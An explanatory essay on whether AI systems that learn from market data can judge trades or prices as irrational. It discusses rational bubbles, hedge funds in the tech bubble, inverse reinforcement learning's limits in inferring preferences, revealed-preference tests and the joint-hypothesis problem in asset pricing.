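# Can AI systems distinguish rational from irrational market behaviour, or do they only model correlations?

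## What makes market behaviour rational or irrational?

Economists use rationality as a standard for judging people's choices and beliefs, and the prices their trading produces. They use it to explain why share prices usually bear some relation to company earnings, and they attribute manias and crashes to a lack of it. Computer systems that learn from market records now forecast prices, imitate traders and place their own orders. Whether such a system can identify a trade or a price as irrational, or only as rare or loss-making, depends first on what "irrational" means. Economists and philosophers use the word in at least four ways, and a single purchase can be irrational in one sense but not in another.

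Suppose an asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period forever, and money in the bank earns 5% per period. The asset's *fundamental value*, the present value of its expected payments, is 3/0.05 = 60, because 60 in the bank would also earn 3 per period. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the price of this asset in a laboratory market. If someone buys it at 90, has she made a mistake?

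### Four standards for one purchase

Decision theorists start by asking whether the purchase fits the buyer's own beliefs and wants. An option's *expected utility* is the average of how much an agent values each possible outcome, weighted by its probability, and a consistent agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the buyer is *risk-neutral*, meaning that she values money in proportion to its amount, and plans to sell after one period. If she thinks the price will stay at 90, she expects buying to get her 90 + 3 = 93, while the bank would turn her 90 into 94.5. Buying is then irrational by this standard, whatever the price does next. If she thinks the price will jump to 120, buying is rational by the same standard, which doesn't test whether her forecast is reasonable.

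The usual argument for consistency is that inconsistent preferences cost money, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with the "money pump". A trader who will swap gold for silver, silver for copper, and copper plus a small fee for gold ends up where he started, minus the fee, and can repeat the cycle. The same entry treats expected utility as only a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four major challenges to it, including aversion to risk.

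To fault the forecast of 120 itself, economists use *rational expectations*, the assumption that traders' forecasts equal the average outcome implied by the true model of the market. Under this standard, a forecast may miss on any one day, but forecasts must not be too high or too low on average, given the information the trader has. To meet it in the market that Saxena and colleagues built, a trader would have to know both the equation that sets the price and what everyone else expects, but participants received neither piece of information. A trader who reasons carefully can also fall short of rational expectations, because records that predate a change in the market may lead them to err in the same direction for a long time.

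Comparing the price with fundamental value tests the market, and the result is the same for every buyer in it. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, a price of 90 for something worth 60 should not last. The lecture notes *Bubbles and Crashes* (Levin, 2006) argue that even if many traders are irrational, rational *arbitrageurs* (well-informed traders who profit from mispricing) will push the price back to fundamental value. Whether 90 is too high depends on the interest rate. It is too high at the 5% assumed in the example, but investors who demanded 6% for bearing the asset's risk would value it at 50, and those content with 3.33% would value it at 90 and see no mispricing. This is one reason why efficiency is so hard to test on real prices.

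Philosophers also ask whether a person has good reasons for her beliefs and actions. A buyer who expects a price of 91.5 next period because of her horoscope can be perfectly consistent, and accurate too if the price does average 91.5, but she has no good reason for her forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) separates coherence among a person's attitudes ("structural" rationality) from responsiveness to reasons ("substantive" rationality), meaning whether the considerations available to her support what she believes and does. An outsider can spot incoherence without knowing a person's circumstances, but he needs to know what information she had before he can judge how well she responded to reasons.

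Some philosophers would not call this last standard "rationality". Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, argues against defining rationality as responding correctly to reasons. The encyclopedia entry recounts his well-known case of Lois, who doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, yet she is hardly irrational if she does. Defenders of the standard reply that only the reasons within a person's evidence count, so Lois responds correctly to hers. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend keeping both notions of rationality and argue that the distinction between them is deep. For markets, the label matters less than the defenders' reply, under which a buyer is judged on the evidence she had and not on facts that nobody could have expected her to know.

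### Buying at 90 when the value is 60

The risk-neutral buyer who plans to sell after one period could instead have put her 90 in the bank and ended up with 90 × 1.05 = 94.5. The asset pays her a dividend of 3, so she breaks even if she sells it for 91.5 and comes out ahead if she sells it for more. She can know that the fundamental value is 60 and still have a reason to buy, if she has good evidence that someone will pay 92. Her purchase is then consistent and her forecast may well be accurate, even though the price is 30 too high.

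The next buyer faces the same sum. At each step the break-even price is 1.05 times the current price, minus 3. Subtract 60 from both sides and the rule becomes simpler: the excess over 60 must grow by exactly 5% per period. That gives the formula

price = 60 + c × 1.05^t

where t counts periods and c is the excess at the start. With c = 30 the price is 90 now and 60 + 31.5 = 91.5 one period later, the same figure as before. The buyer's 5% return consists of a dividend worth 3.33% of the price and a capital gain of 1.67%. After fifty periods on this path the price would be about 404, the dividend would be worth less than 1% of it, and nearly all of the return would come from the rise in price.

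Economists call a sustained rise of a price above fundamental value a *bubble*. A bubble is *rational* if it grows just fast enough for correct expectations of resale to justify buying. *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) expresses today's price as the present value of all future dividends plus the limit of the present value of the resale price as the resale date goes to infinity. If the price settles at 60, discounting shrinks the second term to zero. On the path above, the price grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the second term is 30, which is the amount people pay purely in order to sell again. The paper also shows that, in economies without aggregate uncertainty, a bubble exists if and only if the sum of the dividend-price ratios over all future periods is finite. At a constant price of 60, the ratio stays at 5%, so the sum is infinite. On the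 bubble path, the ratio falls towards zero fast enough for the sum to be finite.

Economists have long disputed whether fully rational traders could sustain a price bubble. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, argued that speculation generally rests on inconsistent plans, which rational expectations rule out, and that bubbles depend on traders being short-sighted. The reasoning is clearest when trading has a known last date. Nobody will pay more than the value of the remaining dividends on that date, so nobody will pay more the day before, and the same applies to each earlier day back to the present. In the market of Saxena and colleagues, a ceiling of 1,000 on forecasts has a similar effect. Once traders learn of it, the only price compatible with rational expectations is 60.

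An infinite horizon prevents the unravelling, but an excess that grows at 5% must eventually exceed the savings of any economy that grows more slowly. Hirano and Toda report a 1997 result by Santos and Woodford that rules out rational bubbles when dividends are a non-negligible share of an economy's resources. They contrast this with models in which a bubble is unavoidable when dividends grow faster than the interest rate that would prevail without the asset but more slowly than the economy.

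The smooth path is also unrealistic because real bubbles burst. A Reserve Bank of Australia survey, *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, describes an extension by Blanchard and Watson in which the bubble survives each period only with some probability. Rational investors can then buy even when they are certain that it will eventually collapse, as long as the price rises fast enough while it lasts. If the bubble at 90 has a 90% chance of surviving one more period and the price otherwise falls to 60, the surviving price must be 95 for the expected price to be 91.5 (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60).

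The rational bubble is more useful as a counterexample than as a description of any actual boom. A price that is too high is not enough to show that the buyer is irrational, because that also depends on what the buyer could expect to sell for.

### Informed traders in a real boom

In actual markets some traders are probably mistaken, and the practical question is how informed traders respond. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), which Levin's notes explain, presents a model in which informed traders together have enough money to end a bubble but choose not to.

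The price in their model grows faster than the interest rate, at first because the underlying businesses are improving. At some unknown moment the improvement stops justifying the growth, but over-optimistic traders keep buying and the price keeps climbing. Rational traders discover this one after another, and none of them knows whether she found out earlier or later than the others. The bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold, so a single seller cannot end it, and whoever sells early gives up the remaining growth. At every moment, each trader therefore weighs the extra growth she earns by staying against her expected loss from a crash. The extra growth is g − r, where g is the growth rate of the price and r is the interest rate. The expected loss is h × b, where h is the probability per unit of time that the bubble bursts and b is the fraction of the price that would be lost. She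 holds as much as she can while h is below (g − r)/b, and sells out when h rises above it.

If an asset worth 60 trades at 90, a third of its price is bubble. If holding it earns 2 percentage points more per period than a bank deposit, then under the rule an investor should stay in until she thinks the chance of a crash is above 0.02/(1/3), or 6%, per period.

Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that if rational traders discover the bubble at sufficiently scattered times, their selling never bursts it. The bubble grows to its maximum size and collapses for outside reasons, long after every rational trader knows about it. The proof depends on over-optimistic traders, who hold the price up, and on uncertainty about timing. As the differences in information shrink to nothing, the bubble disappears. This bubble differs from a rational bubble in the sense of the formula, where nobody is wrong, because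 here the rational traders are right to bet that the over-optimistic ones will stay wrong for a while.

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, looked for this behaviour in the boom that peaked in March 2000. They used the quarterly shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report to the American securities regulator from 1998 to 2000. They treated the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales as the overpriced segment. The managers raised the share of their stock portfolios in that segment from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, just before the final run-up. At the peak the share was 31%, compared with 21% for the market as a whole. The reports leave out short positions (bets on a fall), so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology stocks, and found that short positions had not cancelled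 the exposure.

This matters for the efficient markets hypothesis because the argument for it relies on sophisticated traders to correct prices. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks*, Nagel calls their supposed counter-trading "the main argument for why bubbles could not happen".

The timing of the managers' trades suggests that they noticed the bubble. On average, the funds owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while their other holdings did not notably outperform. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample covers twelve quarters, the 4.5% is significant only at the 10% level, and Brunnermeier and Nagel themselves warn that so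 short a period gives little power to distinguish skill from luck. Even skilled timing would not show that the managers knew the stocks were overpriced, since a trader with no view on value could sense when a stock will fall.

A later paper, *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), covers the years from 1997 and reports that hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers of technology stocks among institutions. When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold broadly and individuals bought faster. The two studies are good evidence that sophisticated traders did not trade against the bubble, but weaker evidence that they knew it was a bubble.

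### Irrational, unlucky, unusual, unprofitable

Statements from two of the managers add to the evidence from their holdings. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for George Soros, and Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger Management, both thought technology stocks were overpriced. Robertson sold nearly all of his in 1999. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one Tiger fund in the last three months of that year, and he announced its liquidation in March 2000, just as technology stocks began to fall. The Soros firm instead increased its share in technology from less than 20% to about 60% in a single quarter. It gained from the final rise and attracted new money, but it still held a lot of technology stock when prices fell. Druckenmiller resigned in April. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, as quoted by Abreu and Brunnermeier.

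Neither man's losses show that he was irrational. Robertson was right about the prices, but his refusal to buy was ruinous because his clients would not wait. Druckenmiller's position may have been sensible given the odds he could see, but that depends on how well he estimated them, which the outcome alone cannot settle. Profit is no better as a sign of sound judgement, since the buyer with the horoscope may do very well by selling at 100.

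A rational purchase can turn out badly. Suppose the next price in the example is equally likely to be 103 or 80, which averages 91.5. A risk-neutral buyer who pays 90 gets a fair deal, but half the time she ends up with 83, including the dividend of 3, when the bank would have given her 94.5. Or suppose that audited accounts falsely list the dividend as 4.5. A buyer who trusts them will calculate a value of 4.5/0.05 = 90 and pay it, which puts her in the same position as Lois with the fish.

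Rarity is a poor guide too. Robertson's firm was one of the few large ones that resisted the boom, and Brunnermeier and Nagel cite a figure of 0.3% for short-selling specialists' share of hedge fund assets in 2000. Judging trades by how common they were would have marked these investors as irrational and the crowd as rational. Yet part of the crowd was probably buying for bad reasons. Greenwood and Nagel found in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* that around the peak, younger mutual fund managers held more technology stock than their older colleagues, relative to their style benchmarks, and that only the younger managers chased trends in these stocks. Chasing a trend is not always a mistake, since it can be profitable if the trend continues. But a young manager who assumed that prices would keep rising because they had risen, and a hedge fund that planned to sell before the boom ended,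 could have bought the same stock on the same day at the same price. Three of the four standards distinguish them by the beliefs, aims and evidence behind their orders.

### Four kinds of machine

Several quite different systems go by the name of AI in markets, and each would do something different with the purchase at 90.

A *learned predictor* is a model fitted to data to forecast actions or outcomes from a description of the situation. A predictor of actions takes the price, its recent path, the dividend and perhaps the trader's earlier orders, and estimates what the trader will do. It might estimate a 70% probability that the trader will buy. A predictor of returns takes a similar description and estimates what the asset will earn, for instance by forecasting that the next price will be 91.5.

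A trading agent trained by reward places orders itself. After its orders, it receives a numerical reward, typically the profit, sometimes minus a penalty for risk. Training adjusts the agent towards orders that bring a higher total reward. Such an agent might buy at 90 because buying in similar conditions brought high rewards during training.

A language model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and its developers usually then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. The text includes finance textbooks, market gossip and many arguments about bubbles, so the model can produce the sentence "that purchase was irrational" as easily as a price forecast.

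A purchase's *normative status* is whether it was justified or mistaken by some standard, as opposed to how common it was or what followed. A probability, a forecast or an order does not express a judgement of that status. A sentence from a language model can have the form of such a judgement, but that leaves open what the judgement is based on. The question is whether a system that learns from market records, or from text about markets, can represent the normative status of a trade or a price separately from its frequency and its profit. A strict test would compare two equally common and equally profitable purchases at 90, one by the buyer with the horoscope and one by a buyer with good evidence that the price would reach 91.5. The system passes if something in it differs between the two cases because only one of the buyers had a reason.

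## Can investors' trades show whether they were rational?

That test requires knowing which buyer consulted a horoscope, but market records list only orders, prices and times, not reasons. Anyone who wants to judge the two buyers must infer what they wanted and how they reasoned from what they did. Computer scientists call the automated version *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm infers people's aims from a record of their behaviour. How well it can infer them depends on what its designers assume about those people.

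### One habit, four explanations

Suppose an investor owns two shares that both trade at 50. She paid 40 for one and 60 for the other, and she has no reason to expect either to do better than the other. She needs cash, so she must sell one of them. The government taxes gains at 20%, and she has other gains that she can set a loss against. Selling the winner therefore costs her 2 in tax, while selling the loser saves her 2. The share she keeps will have the opposite tax effect when she sells it, but selling the loser first is still better because money now is worth more than money later. She sells the winner anyway, and does the same whenever she faces such a choice.

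Economists call this habit of selling assets that have gained and keeping those that have lost the *disposition effect*. If we assume she only wants money, it looks like a mistake, because the prices she once paid affect her future wealth only through tax, and tax favours selling the losers. But she may enjoy closing a trade at a profit so much that she is happy to pay tax early to do it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by a *reward function*, a numerical description of what she wants, and a *planner*, the procedure, sound or biased, that turns what she wants into what she does. Applying the planner p to the reward function R gives her *policy*, p(R), which is what she would do in every possible situation. Her trades reveal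 at most the policy. Trying to work out both p and R from it is like trying to identify two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. The first could be any number except zero, and the second would be 12 divided by the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that reward functions are just as unconstrained. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy in question, so it is compatible with any wants. They also build three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour. The table below applies them to the seller of winners, with the everyday explanation in the last row.

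| What she wants | Value of selling the winner | Value of selling the loser | How she chooses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | Fully rational |
| The opposite | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | Fully irrational |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Sells the winner, whatever she wants | No aim to serve or fail |
| Money | −2 | 2 | Avoids taking a loss | Biased |

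All four explanations predict the same sale, and recording more sales would not help the observer choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so even a learned predictor that forecast her every order perfectly would not show which explanation is correct.

Watching her in new conditions doesn't help either. If she always chose the best means to her ends, an observer could work out most of what she wanted by watching her in enough different environments. But when her rationality is also in doubt, each explanation can be adjusted to fit the new behaviour. Suppose the government abolishes the tax and she starts selling losers. She may want to sell winners only when there is a tax, or she may want the reverse and still pick the option she values least.

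This would be a serious problem for an automated adviser that tried to learn her aims from her trades. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the adviser did, some reward function compatible with her behaviour would make its advice at least half as bad as the worst possible advice. They see their overall result as an example of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

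### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simpler hypotheses doesn't rule out absurd explanations of behaviour, such as that an investor wants to lose money and keeps failing. Scientists usually rely on that preference to reject absurd hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

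Their argument goes in two steps. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can get the policy by running one on the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. And anyone who has the policy can build the three extreme explanations from it, again with very little code. "She wants exactly this", for example, consists of the policy, an instruction to give the value 1 to whatever the policy prescribes, and a rule to pick the highest value. If c is the length of the extra code and K stands for complexity, then

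K(extreme explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c.

If we also reverse both parts of the everyday explanation, she wants to lose money, but her planner makes her act as a biased lover of money would. The two reversals cancel, so her trades stay the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she likes money or hates it.

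Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the everyday explanation is more complex than the extreme ones, because a realistic planner would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Their example is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much she will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the planner would need figures for both. They add that judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures and even from one occasion to the next, which suggests that these judgements contain information that isn't in the behaviour. I think most readers would find this argument plausible, but it is much weaker than a proof.

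The result also depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for some pairs of languages that amount is enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the everyday explanation is the single symbol 0 and every rival explanation takes pages. They therefore restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as running a planner or reversing a sign. They acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Designing a language to favour the everyday explanation does little to avoid the result, because the designer would have to know beforehand that this explanation was right.

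Small margins are a better reason for caution. People who turn simplicity into probability usually halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so an explanation ten bits shorter than its rival is about a thousand times more probable. The inequality allows the everyday explanation to win by up to c bits in a language that happens to suit it. Simplicity might then pick the right answer, but only because of the choice of language, and no one can tell from her trades which language to choose.

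### What consistent choices reveal

Economists have long asked whether any stable set of preferences could have produced a person's choices. This question is narrower than whether the person was rational, and it can be answered from the choices themselves. Suppose a shopper buys two goods. When they cost 2 and 1, he buys four of the first and one of the second, written (4,1), and spends 9. When they cost 1 and 2, he buys (1,4) and again spends 9. Each time, he turned down the other bundle even though it would have cost only 6. If he always prefers more to less, no fixed ranking of bundles explains both purchases.

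The general test is the *Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP. A person directly reveals a preference for bundle x over bundle y if he buys x when y costs no more. GARP requires that if he reveals a preference for x over y, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, x must cost at least as much as y whenever he buys y. The shopper breaks this rule because he revealed a preference for (4,1) over (1,4), but also paid 9 for (1,4) when (4,1) cost 6. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains it, provided the person always wants more of something.

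This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because GARP fixes the planner in advance by assuming that the shopper picks the best bundle he can afford. It also requires his wants to concern the goods alone, which rules out defending "he wants exactly what he does" by saying that he wants (4,1) at one set of prices and (1,4) at the other. The proviso about wanting more excludes total indifference, which would fit any purchases.

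Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used GARP to score ordinary people. Each of 1,182 Dutch adults made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The price of a point in each account varied from choice to choice. The score is the fraction to which a person's budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The shopper's budgets would have to shrink from 9 to 6, so he scores 0.67. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average was 0.881 in the 2013 working paper.

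The scores seem to measure something that matters outside the experiment. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and the link held up when the researchers controlled for other likely influences. This link is still a correlation, and a low score can come from a misplaced click or a crude rule of thumb as well as from inconsistent preferences.

A high score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Suppose a budget buys 50 points in the first account or 100 in the second. Someone who always puts everything in the first account is perfectly consistent, but she accepts an even chance of 50 points when she could have had the same chance of 100. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. This stricter test works only because the researchers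 knew the odds and assumed that nobody cares which account pays.

An analyst who studies real investors has less evidence to work with. The shopper's tastes may have changed between the two purchases, in which case each purchase may have been the best one for him at the time. A similar explanation is even more plausible for investors, because news arrives between trades and changes what they expect. Choi and colleagues could largely rule this out by holding the information constant, which nobody can do for a brokerage account.

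Whether the seller of winners looks rational also depends on how her options are described. She chose less money if the options were 48 and 52 in cash, with a share worth 50 left over either way, but she did nothing inconsistent if they were taking a profit and admitting a loss.

### Assumptions that restore inference

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. These may not need to be very strong. For example, anyone who assumes that investors generally prefer more money to less can dismiss the explanations that an investor wants nothing or hopes to lose money.

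Mathematical work supports this reply in some settings. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can use people's yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty to work out how they weigh one kind of mistake against another, even if they don't decide optimally. This is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. Intuitively, cautious and bold investors will both buy a share that is almost sure to rise, so the purchase reveals little about how cautious the buyer is.

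Another approach is to build particular biases into the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person prefers $100 today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), so she will switch to the $100 as the date approaches.

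Evans and colleagues applied their model to a simulated character who ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the character took a long detour that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting implied that the character preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café and sometimes gave in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought the character preferred the café, though the margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. An observer can thus infer that someone's most common choice isn't the one she prefers, but only if the observer already knows that people can give in to temptation.

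Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated 12 kinds of agent that searched a grid for rewards, including short-sighted, overconfident and randomly erring ones. An algorithm then inferred which rewards each agent was seeking, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward someone could collect by acting on the inference. The average was 67.0% when the algorithm assumed that the agents were perfectly rational, and 79.7% when it assumed that they were rational apart from random errors. When it instead learned how the agents planned, the average was 89.5% if it could first study tasks with known rewards, and 86.4% if it started from a nearly rational planner and adjusted it.

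Without either kind of help, the yield was about zero, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Yet one of these unaided versions was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grid, it predicted the moves of a perfectly rational agent with 72.4% accuracy, against 63.6% for the same method with a nearly rational starting point. Even so, it had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence that a method can predict behaviour accurately without identifying the aims behind it, although the agents were simple and simulated.

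### When the assumed bias is wrong

Most inference methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often and that their errors are random. Such a method would be badly wrong about the investor who sells her winners. It could treat one costly sale as a random error, but not a hundred in a row, so it would infer that she likes selling winners.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to measure how much wrong assumptions about a person's rationality distort inferences about her preferences. Treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias gave better inferences than assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength of the bias was somewhat wrong. With an accurate model, some biases made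 people's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality would. In one simulation, a far-sighted driver behaved the same way whether or not she liked speed, while a short-sighted driver began to overtake only if she liked speed.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how accurate a model of people's choices has to be to infer what they want. They construct cases, which they consider contrived, where a tiny error in the model produces a huge error about what people want. They also prove that if a person's choices respond smoothly enough to changes in what she wants, the expected error about her wants is at most proportional to the error in the model. In their experiments, small errors in the model did little harm.

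Skalse and Abate are less optimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they point out that all the standard models are wrong about people to some degree, and they work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inference fails. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors about what people want.

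Both groups can be right, because Hong and colleagues rely on a condition that some behaviour violates. It is hard to tell whether the condition holds for a real investor. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have no independent record of what real people want against which to check their inferences. Asking people directly requires further assumptions about how their answers relate to what they want.

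### Traders with labels

Designers of simulated markets avoid this problem by choosing the reward functions themselves. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained trading agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded every agent for returns, adjusted for risk and trading costs. They gave the "rational arbitrageur" extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading, and the "retail herd-follower" a bonus for holding more of an asset after its price had risen and less after it had fallen. The designers attached these labels to the reward functions before any agent had traded.

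On two of the three cryptocurrencies, a version of the "rational" agent learned to hold nothing. Aldridge and colleagues attributed this to the strong penalty on volatility and did not count it as rational behaviour. They may be right that the training went wrong, and the study is only a small pilot. But staying out of a volatile market is not obviously a mistake for an agent that loses reward for volatility, so they must have judged rationality partly by a standard that isn't in the reward function.

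The herd-follower is rational by the standard of expected utility, because it prefers the trades it makes. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that if the bonus is large enough, buying after a rise and selling after a fall is the only choice that maximises a short-sighted agent's expected reward.

Aldridge also considers what happens when traders who care only about profit share a market with these herd-followers. In her model, betting against the herd always loses money on average, while joining it pays whenever the expected gain exceeds the trading fee. The profit-seekers then buy after a rise, just as the herd-followers do. If the fee were higher, the profit-seekers would stop, while the herd-followers would carry on as long as their bonus outweighed the cost. An observer could then tell who was trading for profit, but still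 couldn't say that the herd-followers were making a mistake without knowing that they, too, were supposed to be trading for profit.

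## Can prices show that a market has become irrational?

To compare a price with fundamental value, an observer needs to know that value, but not what the herd-followers or anyone else wanted from their trades. The asset that pays 3 per period is worth 60 only because the example fixes its dividend and the interest rate. No one can look up a real company's future dividends or the return that investors ought to demand for holding its shares.

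### Two hypotheses in one test

Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient markets hypothesis, wrote in 1991 that "market efficiency per se is not testable". Lamont and Thaler (2003) quote the remark in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* to explain the *joint-hypothesis problem*. Any test of whether prices are right also tests the economist's model of what the right price is. If prices fail the test, either the prices or the model could be wrong.

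Economists usually run such tests on returns. The best-known model, the capital asset pricing model, relates a share's expected return to its *beta*, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Suppose the bank pays 5% and investors expect the market to earn 10%. A share with a beta of 1.2 should then earn 5 + 1.2 × (10 − 5) = 11%. If such shares have averaged 14% for decades, traders may have underpriced them all that time. Or the shares may carry another risk that beta doesn't measure, and investors wanted an extra 3 percentage points a year for bearing it.

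Economists have long argued about *value stocks*, which are cheap relative to measures such as the company's accounting value. Lamont and Thaler report that some economists think these stocks are too cheap compared with fashionable growth stocks, while Fama and Kenneth French think they are riskier. A trader who bets that technology shares are overpriced relative to oil shares faces the same difficulty, because the prices may properly reflect a difference in risk, liquidity or tax that the trader has overlooked.

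A recent model makes the ambiguity explicit. Qiu (2026), in *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, splits the expected return on a risky investment, over and above the safe rate, into two parts:

expected excess return = forecasting error + reward for risk

The forecasting error is the gap between the true average return and the average return investors expect. If an investment earns 4% more than money in the bank, forecasting error could account for all, some or none of that 4%.

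Qiu makes progress by assuming that investors learn from past returns but ignore the possibility of sudden breaks. Qiu then measures how much better a statistical model that allows for breaks would have predicted each return than these investors would have. This difference measures investors' error only if real investors form beliefs in the way the model assumes. And when a large error precedes high long-run returns on standard investment strategies, Qiu interprets those returns as a reward for bearing uncertainty, so the explanation still involves a reward for risk.

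### Why sentiment can look like risk

Many economists have hoped that shared movements in prices would show whether a market is rational. Share prices tend to rise and fall in groups, and a few *common factors*, such as the movement of the whole market or the gap between value and growth stocks, account for much of this. If shares that are more exposed to a factor also earn more on average, the natural conclusion is that investors dislike the factor's swings and demand higher returns for bearing them. John Cochrane argued in 2011 that behavioural theories don't naturally produce this pattern. A psychological bias might explain why shares that have recently risen keep rising, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would all fall together the next month.

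Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018) answer in *Interpreting Factor Models* that arbitrageurs would produce the pattern even if sentiment caused every difference in expected returns. Their argument relies on the *Sharpe ratio*, an investment's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. A trade with a very high Sharpe ratio is a *near-arbitrage* because it makes money almost every year.

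Suppose that sentimental investors overpay for some shares and neglect similar ones. An arbitrageur can buy a neglected share and bet against its overpriced counterpart. If this earns her 2% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, her Sharpe ratio is only 0.1. But if she spreads her money equally across 400 such pairs with independent returns, the portfolio's standard deviation falls to 20/√400 = 1%, and its Sharpe ratio rises to 2. The American stock market's annual Sharpe ratio was about 0.4 between 1927 and 2001, based on a monthly figure in Lamont and Thaler. A trade this good would attract many arbitrageurs, and their buying and selling would close most of the price gap.

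Now suppose that the pairs share a common factor with a standard deviation of 12%, and that the rest of the risk is independent. The arbitrageur can't diversify the factor away however many pairs she holds, so her Sharpe ratio never gets above 2/12, or about 0.17. With a ratio that low, she trades cautiously and the gap persists.

Substantial mispricing therefore lasts mainly where it lines up with a common factor. Exposure to that factor then explains average returns, as it would if all investors were rational and saw the factor as a risk. Little other mispricing remains, because arbitrageurs have removed it. Kozak and colleagues conclude that testing whether factors explain returns cannot distinguish between different models of what investors believe. Sentiment and risk can also both be part of the explanation, as they are here, since sentiment caused the mispricing and risk deterred arbitrageurs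 from eliminating it.

Their evidence fits the argument. They built factors from the combinations of shares that account for most of the shared movement, using a statistical method and no economic theory about what those combinations represent. These factors explained average returns about as well as the popular models did. A learned predictor could presumably find them too, but that would not help determine whether they reflect investors' fear of risk or their mistakes.

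The argument needs only a few arbitrageurs with money to trade. Under it, the one finding that would count against a well-functioning market is a near-arbitrage that persists for years in full view. Researchers can always find apparent examples in old data, but Kozak and colleagues leave open whether any are robust.

### Whether the explanation survives new data

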